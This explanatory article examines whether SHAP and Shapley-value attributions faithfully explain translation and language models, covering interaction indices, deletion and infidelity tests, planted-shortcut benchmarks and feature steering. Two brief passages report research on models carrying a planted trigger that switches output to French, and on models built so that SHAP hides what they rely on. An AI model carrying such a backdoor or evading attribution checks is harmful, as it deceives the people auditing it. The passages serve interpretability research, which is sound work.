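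The example is correct, but "irrelevant" is a strong word for feature 1, because the tree does use it. If one of the other features were 1, feature 1 would decide the output. With everything hidden, the chance of an output of 1 is 3/16, and revealing that feature 1 is 0 doubles it. The score accurately reflects this increase. It misleads only readers who want to know what keeps this particular output at 0, but many readers do want to know that.

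To see how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and across all functions this happened for about 10% of inputs. An irrelevant feature had the top score for about 0.16% of inputs. These percentages can't be transferred to translation, because a trained model is not a function picked at random.

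Later papers found such examples in a wider range of models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they exist for any number of yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends them to models whose numerical outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate as their inputs change.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* uses the same vocabulary for a different objection, that Shapley values give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise and another measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first. The second sensor gives no information about the signal on its own, but the output depends on it, so an explanation of the model should give it credit.

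### Is the value function to blame?

In their first paper on the decision tree, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explanation were fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) instead argues that the formula is fine and that researchers have been giving it the wrong value function. The paper replaces the average of the model's output with a function that equals 1 if the visible features guarantee an output close to the original, and 0 otherwise.

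A model with two features illustrates the problem. It outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. Both features are 1 in the input to explain, and "close" here means less than 0.5 away.

| Visible features | Average output | Is the output guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 | 0 |
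| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of feature 1** | **0** | **1** |
| **Score of feature 2** | **0.25** | **0** |

Under the usual value function, revealing feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second. These effects cancel, so feature 1 scores zero even though it determines the output. Under the new value function, it gets all the credit. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

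Computing them is NP-hard, even for some restricted classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. For a translation model, a guarantee would require checking every possible way to fill the gaps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion ways to fill just three gaps.

A version that takes less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, then runs SHAP as usual. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and this version never did. But these trees had more than two possible outputs. The four-feature tree above has only two, and its new payoff is 1 minus the old one, so every score changes sign and feature 1 still ranks first by magnitude.

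Something similar would be easy to try on translation: score whether "Los" stays the model's most likely token, rather than its log odds. This would also remove the exaggerated differences between "very likely" and "nearly certain". But it wouldn't distinguish the two games at the start of this section, because their payoffs are already 0 or 1, and even the full correction gives every word 0.5 in both. A better value function can fix what the scores measure, but it still gives each word only one number.

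### Giving pairs their own scores

The obvious remedy is to score combinations too. For two words, the interaction is what they contribute together beyond what each contributes alone:

$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

It is +1 when the model needs both words and −1 when either is enough. The same idea extends to larger groups. Let m(T) be the part of v(T) that no smaller group within T accounts for. The Shapley value then divides each of these parts equally among the group's members:

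$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The table applies this to the two games and to the log-odds example from the first section, in which A scored 4 and B scored 2.

| | Both needed | Either is enough | Log-odds example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of A and B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley value of A | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
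| Shapley value of B | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

SHAP already computes something like this for the Spanish demonstration. The surplus it spreads over each group's tokens is the interaction between the group's two halves when the rest of the sentence is visible.

The interaction between two words depends on whether the output is measured in log odds or probability. Suppose each word adds 3 to the log odds whether or not the other is visible, so their interaction on that scale is zero. If the log odds start at −4, the probability is 0.02 with neither word, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both. The interaction in probability is then +0.36, as if the words reinforced each other. If the log odds start at −1, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.99, and the interaction is −0.50, as if the words were redundant.

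A complete list of interactions is as long as the list of masked sentences, so in practice researchers stop at pairs or triples. They then have to decide what to do with the larger interactions. For example, if a model needs three words together, scores for single words and pairs leave out the interaction among all three.

| Method | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
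| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

In an input of n words, the Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over every set S of other words that might be visible, weighting each set by |S|!(n−|S|−2)!/(n−1)!. These scores don't add up to the output. The Shapley–Taylor index makes them add up by assigning the leftover to the pairs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) uses weighted least squares to choose the scores that best predict the model's output on masked inputs.

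With two of the three words visible, the true payoff is 0, but the Shapley–Taylor scores add up to 1/3 and the Faith-Shap scores to 1/6. With one word visible, Shapley–Taylor correctly predicts 0, while Faith-Shap predicts −1/6. Over these six cases, Faith-Shap's total squared error is half that of Shapley–Taylor. Still, no reader would guess from a score of −1/6 that the output is impossible without the word. Pair scores do better than word scores, but they can misrepresent how three words act together, as word scores can for two.

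### How much do single scores miss?

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of tokens. Twenty tokens have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a thousand tokens have about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of earlier interaction methods at around 20 features. Its method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

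SPEX rewrites the payoff as a sum with one term for each group of tokens. A term changes sign whenever one more token in its group becomes visible, and its coefficient says how much the group matters. In the two games at the start, the single words have a coefficient of −1/4 each time, and only the pair's coefficient differs, at +1/4 when the model needs both words and −1/4 when either is enough. (The constant term differs too.) The algorithm finds the large coefficients in three steps:

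1. It hides tokens in patterns that sort all the coefficients into a small number of bins. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one.
2. It shifts the patterns. Each shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which tokens are in the group.
3. It reads the resulting signs as a codeword that identifies the group, using an error-correcting code so that a little noise doesn't matter.

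This avoids listing every group but still requires many model runs. With the paper's settings, an input of n tokens takes about 3,840 × log₂ n runs, which is roughly 17,000 for 20 tokens and 38,000 for 1,000. SHAP's default limit is 500 runs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, a decoder-only language model. For the generated answers, they scored the original answer against each masked input, much as SHAP does with a translation. They then hid tokens at random in 10,000 new ways per example and measured how much of the variation in the model's output each explanation predicted (R²). SPEX beat the single-score methods by up to 20% on long inputs, but the best older interaction methods did about as well as SPEX on short ones.

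The masks were new, so the gain doesn't come only from fitting more numbers to the same data. But random masks hide about half the input on average, so some of the gain may come from predicting how the model reacts to damaged text. A second test is closer to what users care about, because it removes only the few most influential features from the complete input. On long inputs, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by the single-score methods.

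*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces the computation needed to find interactions by a factor of ten. Large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same features, so the method fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. Compared with single scores, it predicted the outputs 20% better and picked features that influenced the output over 20% more. If these figures carried over to translation, single scores would still describe much of a model's behaviour on masked sentences, and the part they miss would matter most for phrases like idioms.

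One of the SPEX examples resembles an idiom. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", but that word alone wouldn't obviously explain the error. SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the combination led the model to answer as if this were the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues say only that the model may have overfitted. Rewording the puzzle without those words would be a good way to check.

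Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, studied how tokens interact in idioms and other fixed expressions in BERT and GPT-2. For each pair of tokens, they replaced each token separately and then both together with padding, and calculated the interaction from the changes in the model's predictions. Pairs within the same expression often interacted more strongly than average pairs at the same distance. This held at all distances in BERT, but in GPT-2 it appeared mainly when the two tokens were further apart and further from the predicted word.

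That fits the idea that models treat idioms as units, but the measure can't confirm it. Singhvi and colleagues used only the size of the interaction, not its sign, so a pair of tokens that the model needs together can get the same value as a pair in which either token is enough. Their formula gives 1 for both games. Also, neither BERT nor GPT-2 is a translation model.

Another option is to score whole phrases, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends after proving that single scores fail even for some very simple functions. Someone who suspects an idiom could treat "kicked the bucket" as one player, which would then get full credit for "pata". This works only if the suspicion is right. Merging "Maria" and "her" would also give the pair full credit, but it would hide that either word alone was enough.

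Testing one suspected pair directly takes only four scoring passes: the complete sentence, the sentence without each word in turn, and the sentence without both. If the log odds of "Los" hold steady when only one of "ers" and "have" is missing but drop when both are, either word alone is enough to support "Los". The result still depends on what replaces the hidden words. Because "ers" and "have" are neighbours, SHAP's text masking would replace both with a single "...".

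## How can the scores be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Nobody can look up how much "ers" contributed to "Los", but researchers can test what its score of 5.11 implies. For instance, hiding "ers" should usually make "Los" less likely. Researchers have also trained a model to depend on a word they chose, then checked whether that word gets a high score. Both tests can expose bad explanations, but passing them is weaker evidence that an explanation is good, because the tester has to make many of the same choices as the explanation method.

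### Scores as predictions

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat scores as predictions of how the output will change when the input does. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of those predictions:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a change to the input x, drawn from a distribution μ that the tester chooses, f is the model's output, and Iᵀφ is the change that the scores φ predict. For source tokens, the natural version is to hide a random set H of them, add up their scores, and compare the sum with the actual fall in log odds:

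$$\mathbb{E}_{H}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in H}\phi_i-\bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus H)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Perfect scores have an infidelity of 0. The two-token game from the first section shows how much infidelity depends on μ. Its Shapley values were 4 and 2, while hiding each token on its own gave drops of 5 and 3.

| Hidden tokens | Actual fall in log odds | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by single drops |
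|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The single drops have an error of 0 when the test hides one token and 4 when it hides both, while the Shapley values have errors of 1 and 0. If the test is equally likely to hide the first token, the second or both, the average error is 1.33 for the single drops and 0.67 for the Shapley values. Token scores of 4⅓ and 2⅓ would beat both, with an average error of 0.44.

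Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Several well-known methods each have a distribution of changes under which they achieve the lowest possible infidelity. Hiding one feature at a time favours single drops. The distribution that favours Shapley values picks any particular set of k features out of n with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This expression is infinite when k = n, so the scores must add up exactly to the total change. In the two-token game, 4 and 2 are the closest scores to 5 and 3 that sum to 6. So if someone reports that SHAP has the lowest infidelity of any method, it's worth checking whether they measured infidelity with SHAP's own weighting.

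*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has a stricter definition of faithfulness, with two conditions. Agreement means that for every intervention in a stated family, the change predicted from the scores is within a tolerance ξ of the observed change:

$$|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$$

Validity means that the model was trained to handle those interventions, for example on masked sentences. In the two-token game, the Shapley values meet the agreement condition with a tolerance of 1 but not with 0.5. The condition must hold for every intervention, so averaging can't hide a single large error, as it can with infidelity.

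By this definition, SHAP's scores for an ordinary translation model aren't faithful, however well they predict its output on masked sentences, because nobody trained the model to treat "..." as a missing word. That seems too strict, since a model might handle one small gap sensibly without special training. But the definition does separate two problems. Infidelity detects scores that mispredict the model's output on masked sentences. It doesn't detect when masked sentences are poor evidence about the complete one, because the scores can still predict the output on masked sentences perfectly.

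### Hiding the top words first

Many tests ignore the sizes of the scores and use only their order. These deletion tests take the top-ranked words, R, and ask what happens to the probability p of the original output without them, or with nothing else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R),\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it marks as important should make the output less likely. It also has low sufficiency, since those words should be enough to support the output on their own.

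Here is a made-up example with three source tokens. "Los" is masculine and plural. Suppose the model gets the gender of the Spanish noun from "Transform" and can get the number from either "ers" or "have" alone.

| Visible tokens | Probability of "Los" |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only "Transform" | 0.1 |
| "ers", "have" or both, without "Transform" | 0.7 |
| "Transform" with "ers", "have" or both | 0.9 |

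One explanation ranks "ers" first and another ranks "Transform" first. If R is just the top token, "ers" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, much better than the 0.8 for "Transform". But removing "ers" gives a comprehensiveness of 0, because "have" still marks the plural, while removing "Transform" gives 0.2. So the two measures rank these explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict like this. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to settle choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: which comparisons to make, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Their case study is American lenders, who must tell applicants the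 main reasons for refusing credit. In translation, comprehensiveness would matter more to someone looking for a word to edit, and sufficiency to someone checking whether a highlighted phrase could support the output.

Testers also have to decide how many words to count as top-ranked. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Other researchers hide or reveal the words one at a time and plot the result after each step.

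The SHAP library includes a benchmark of this kind, and *SHAP's Text Data Explanation Benchmarking* applies it to an English–Spanish model. "Keep positive" hides every source token, then reveals them from the highest score down. If the ranking is good, the original translation quickly becomes likely again, so a larger area under the curve is better. "Keep negative" starts with the most negative scores instead, and the curve should stay low.

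The table shows the probability of "Los" at each step of the three-token example. The area is the average height of the curve formed by joining the points with straight lines.

| Ranking | Hiding from the top | Area (lower is better) | Revealing from the top | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ers, have, Transform | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| ers, Transform, have | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
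| Transform, ers, have | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The exact Shapley values are 0.33 each for "ers" and "have" and 0.13 for "Transform", which gives the ranking in the top row. That ranking is the best for hiding but not for revealing. The ranking in the middle row is the best for revealing and the worst for hiding. The two tests favor different rankings because hiding the second of two interchangeable words does a lot of damage once the first is hidden, but revealing the second adds nothing once the first is visible.

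The top row also stays at 0.9 in its first step, although "ers" does matter. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to deletion tests in general.

### Grading a masking method by masking

The SHAP notebook's translation benchmark tests the scores with the same masking component that produced them. Suppose a source token scores highly only because hiding it leaves a gap that confuses the model. The test creates the same sort of gap, so the output's probability falls and the high score looks correct. Such a test can show that SHAP summarised the model's behaviour on masked sentences well, but not that this behaviour explains the model's original output. The notebook also uses only ten news summaries and compares SHAP with no other method, so readers can't tell whether its curves are good.

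Using a different stand-in for the test would remove some of the circularity, but the result may then depend on which stand-in the tester picks. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier. They used more than 2,000 pictures and replaced the top-ranked pixels with noise, a fixed colour, a local average or other stand-ins. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the stand-in.

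There is also a proof that two tests can favour different explanation methods even when the model is linear. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so a test that uses zeros favours methods that rank x₂ first. If the test instead adds the same amount of random noise to each input, the output moves three times as far for x₁ as for x₂, whatever their current values. That test favours methods that rank by the gradient, which put x₁ first, although both rankings describe the model correctly.

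Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods was more consistent when they revealed pixels instead of hiding them, but their explanation weakens the case for preferring "keep" tests. Revealing starts from an input with no content, far from anything in the training data, and 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still that unfamiliar. The methods that scored well were those that returned the model to familiar inputs fastest. SHAP's "keep" tests start from a lone "...", so they may have the same weakness, though nobody seems to have measured it for translation.

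Once a test has a formula, people can optimise for it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that directly optimises insertion and deletion curves. The paper sensibly evaluates the method with two kinds of replacement and measures how much the results change with other choices. Even so, a high score from such a method is weak evidence of anything beyond success at the test.

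### When random scores beat real ones

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a simpler flaw in a family of "soft" tests. These tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of hiding a fixed number of top-ranked words. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more of the text, so the model's output stays closer to the original.

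On film reviews, with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average. Established gradient methods such as integrated gradients kept about 20. The random scores then beat all six established methods in the comparison on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for the best of them. (In this version of sufficiency, higher is better.)

The correction is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a target π:

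$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where m is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeated the test with targets from 5% to 95%, on two decoder-only models and five datasets of classification and text generation. Random scores now came last on average sufficiency for both models.

On comprehensiveness, though, random scores beat two or three of the eight other methods on average, even with the correction. The real methods generally had an advantage only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their comparison didn't include SHAP or translation, but it is a good argument for using random scores in every deletion test, since the test gives no evidence that a method is faithful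 if the method can't beat them.

### Comparing languages instead of deleting words

A test could avoid damaged sentences by comparing explanations of similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg reasoned that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. Zaman and Belinkov treat a sentence and its translation as similar inputs, at least for a multilingual model.

Researchers trained multilingual classifiers to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, then gave them the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They scored every word in each version and used word alignments to transfer the scores from the other languages to the matching English words. For example, the scores of German "20" and "Uhr" add up to a score for "8pm". They then correlated the transferred scores with the original English scores. A correlation of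 1 means that the two rankings are identical. The alignments only show which words correspond, so nobody has to say which words ought to be important.

| Method | Correlation between languages |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, by vector length | 0.72 |
| Layer activation, by vector length | 0.70 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.23–0.27 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 0.15–0.20 |
| Gradient times input, by average | 0.06–0.08 |
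| LIME | 0.04–0.07 |

The ranges cover two choices of output to explain, the top answer's score and the training loss. "By vector length" and "by average" are two ways to combine the many numbers a gradient method produces for each word into one number. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the words, whereas the SHAP library uses a tree method for text.

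This result is weaker evidence against Shapley values than it seems, because layer activation nearly got the best score without taking the output into account. It only measures how strongly part of the network responds to each word, so its correlation was exactly the same for both outputs. A method that ignores the output can't faithfully explain it. Yeh and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they measured how much explanations change after small changes to the input, because an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.

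Random sampling may also have lowered the correlation for Shapley values, since two noisy estimates agree less than two exact ones. For a translation model, faithful scores might also differ between languages. For example, "Los" could depend on "ers" when the source is English and on the article "Les" when it is French. Consistency across languages is worth having, but irrelevant scores can also be consistent, so this test can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

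### Planting the answer

If researchers decide in advance what a model will rely on, they do know the right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with classifiers that judge film reviews and detect toxic comments. They invented new tokens, inserted them at random places in real texts, and let the tokens decide the label. They planted three kinds of cue:

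- A single token, where one new token always means "positive" and another always means "negative".
- A token in context, where those tokens count only if a further special token is also present.
- An ordered pair, where the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

They added these examples to the ordinary training data, which made it 20% larger. Then they checked that the models used the cues, with a test set where every text had a cue and nothing else in the text could predict the label. Models trained on the expanded data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing.

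An explanation method's score is its precision, the share of its one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. For a two-token cue, a method that always finds only one of the tokens scores 0.5. These are the ranges over three datasets for BERT.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by vector length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked versions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
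| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP. The most similar method in the table is LIME, which is especially close to KernelSHAP because both fit a linear model to masked inputs, though with different weights. LIME found single tokens almost perfectly but did noticeably worse when two tokens acted together. For a token in context in short film reviews, its precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token but 0.62 with the mask token. The gap between the two baselines for integrated gradients suggests that GradientSHAP, which also averages gradients between a baseline and the input, could be just as sensitive to the choice of baseline.

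No method was best everywhere. The plain gradient, which did so well on BERT, had a precision of only about 0.5 for two-token cues on an LSTM, an older recurrent network. Gradient times input found all single-token cues on the LSTM but at most 59% of them on BERT. So a method that passes on one architecture still needs to be tested on others.

Zhou and colleagues included SHAP, but only for images. To force a model to use a cue they had chosen, they randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that the birds themselves didn't predict the label. Then they changed the photographs with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A model that classified more than 95% of new photographs correctly must have relied almost entirely on the change.

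Nearly all of the attribution should therefore have fallen within the changed region. SHAP was the best of five methods, but it put only 69% there on average. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have put 40% there, and SHAP was roughly halfway between random and correct. It did well with watermarks and less well with other changes. It also worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, which a person would most need help to find.

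Their experiments on text covered other kinds of explanation. In one, they changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" or "a" depending on the review's randomly assigned label. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet articles received just 8.6% of the total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Why a planted word may be too easy

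A method that finds planted tokens may still explain translations poorly, because a planted token decides the output by itself or with one other token, while "elección" may depend a little on half the words in the sentence. Precision also measures only whether the right tokens rank highest, so a method could pass and still be wrong about whether "choice" should score 13.2 or 5.0.

Another problem favours masking methods in particular. Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens into complete sentences, so hiding one leaves the original sentence mostly intact, perhaps with a small gap, and the model has seen many texts like that. Hiding a word from the sentence itself, such as "choice", does far more damage. Masking may therefore work well on planted tokens because they aren't part of the sentence.

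The fixed prefix also complicates tests that use planted cues in translation. With Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's cue "However", for example, a faithful method could give the cue a high score for "Tu" but a score near zero for the matching verb, because "Tu" is already in the prefix. A tester who expected high scores for both words would wrongly fail the method.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If a method misses a token that is known to control the output, there is little reason to trust it with subtler influences. All these tests also assume that nobody designed the model to mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that people can manipulate attributions in general, and that they can build models so that SHAP doesn't reveal what the models rely on.

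### Steering features inside the model

Researchers can also intervene inside the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This extra network re-expresses a model's internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can switch a feature off, or turn it up to steer the model, and see how the output changes. The input text stays complete, so no gaps confuse the model, but the altered internal state may itself be unusual.

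*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses language models with a planted trigger that makes them continue in French. Gradient attribution helped identify the features involved, but the paper treats it only as supporting evidence. In the late layers, a feature can score high because it helps produce the French words, even if changing it doesn't control the trigger.

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP with steering directly. Their SHAP scores are for internal features, not for words of the input, and their task is judging film reviews, not translation. The procedure had four steps:

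1. They took the internal state of GPT-2 Small at the last token of a review and split it into 32,768 features.
2. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these features whether the review was positive. One version was linear and the other was a small neural network.
3. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.
4. They steered 116 of the features one at a time and recorded how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

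They then correlated SHAP's scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, with the effects of steering. For importance, which ignores the sign, the correlation was 0.256 with the linear probe and 0.279 with the neural one. Both were statistically significant but moderate. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither significant.

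SHAP explained the probe, but the steering measured GPT-2's choice of words, so this result doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about the probe. The Shapley values were exact for the linear probe, so any mismatch must come from somewhere else. For example, the probe, which was right about only 76% of reviews, may rely on different features from GPT-2.

The missing direction probably has a simpler cause, which is that the scores were averaged. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which here came from 100 background reviews. Averaging the scores over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset gives the weight times the difference between the feature's averages in the two sets. That difference should be close to zero, and its sign is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights alone, without SHAP, had a directional correlation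 of 0.410 with steering, so they contained information about direction that the averaging removed.

Scores for individual reviews should avoid this cancellation, and they did somewhat better. The test counted only active features and measured their effect by switching them off. Over 100 reviews, the average directional correlation was still low, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one. A SHAP explanation of a translation is also a set of scores for one sentence, so the result for averaged scores is even less relevant to it than this one.

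Xie and Al-Moubayed also checked whether SHAP agreed with other methods. For the neural probe, the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, higher than any of them had with steering. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't confirm that their scores are right, since they may share the same mistake.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's last experiment had a partly known answer. They either added a clearly positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. Then they checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activity had changed than to randomly chosen ones. It did so 79% of the time after additions but only 52% after deletions, close to the 50% expected by chance. The deletions did affect GPT-2's predictions, which shifted between "wonderful" and "awful"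 in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar with images, where the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when the model used both. Translation models must often respond to absence too. If a model writes "El" because an English noun has no plural *s*, SHAP can't credit the missing *s*, because it only assigns scores to tokens that are in the source.

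## What have experiments on translation models found?

In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on translation models, and GradientSHAP came last in all six rankings. However, the experiment measured how much each method's scores helped a second model to translate, and scores can help without being faithful. Neither that study nor the older ones it builds on tested the SHAP library's default masking method. The closest thing to a direct test is still the benchmark in the SHAP notebook, which used ten news summaries and didn't compare SHAP with any other method.

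### From intuition to word alignment

The earliest evidence came from judging whether an example made sense. When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017, they applied it to an English–German system built on LSTMs. The system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". Most of the score for "und" fell on "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" on "morning". The researchers wrote that the results "make intuitive sense". They do, but a bilingual dictionary would give the same pairs, so the match doesn't show that the scores reflect how the system produced its translation.

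"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" relies on axioms rather than empirical tests because every empirical test considered for the paper left it unclear whether a strange result came from the altered input, a misbehaving model, or a misbehaving explanation method.

Word alignment turns the same intuition into a number. Researchers convert an explanation into links between words, usually by linking each target word to its highest-scoring source word. They then compare these with the annotators' links by calculating the alignment error rate:

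$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

Here A is the set of links from the explanation, S is the set the annotators are sure about, and P is S plus the links they consider possible. Suppose the annotators are sure of four links and consider a fifth possible. If an explanation contains five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong, its error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 22%.

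The annotators see the two sentences but never the model, so a low error rate shows only that an explanation is plausible. A faithful explanation can even raise the error rate. For example, an annotator would link all of "transformadores" to "Transformers", including the ending "es". SHAP's scores for "es" are all close to zero, probably because the prefix had already settled the plural, so the top-scoring source token for it is largely arbitrary. That token would be counted as a mistake by SHAP.

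Some target words have no counterpart in the source. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Chinese sentence about a crowded airfield and many delayed flights. The English version joins the two facts with "as a result of", and none of those four words corresponds to anything in the Chinese. In the paper's three test sets, between 4.7% and 9.2% of target words were not linked to any source word, and the alignment error rate leaves them out. These are often the words that most need explaining, because a reader can't guess where they came from. "Los" could easily be one of them, since the English sentence has no article.

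### Can the top-scored words predict the output?

Li and colleagues proposed a test that covers every target word and needs no annotators. If an explanation has found the words that mattered, another model should be able to predict the translation model's next token from those words alone. The test takes the k highest-scoring source words and the k highest-scoring prefix words, together called W, and looks for the surrogate model Q that makes the best predictions:

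$$\min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log Q(\hat y_t\mid W)\bigr]$$

where ŷ with the subscript t is the token that the translation model considers most likely. Nobody can search through all possible surrogates, so the researchers trained three kinds of small network and kept the best. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average above. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the surrogate was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 5.5 equally likely tokens.

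These results are for a German–English transformer with k = 1, so the surrogate received only one source word and one prefix word. Lower values are better.

| Method that chose the words | Trained surrogate | Original model with the other words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one word at a time | 5.5 | 54.3 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.7 | 193.4 |
| Attention | 13.8 | 196.9 |
| Gradient times input, with signs | 119.5 | 13,400 |

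Hiding one word at a time, by replacing its vector with zeros, worked best on all six datasets. The comparison didn't include SHAP, but the result is mildly encouraging for masking methods, since the SHAP library does something similar at the bottom of its tree when `fixed_context` is 1.

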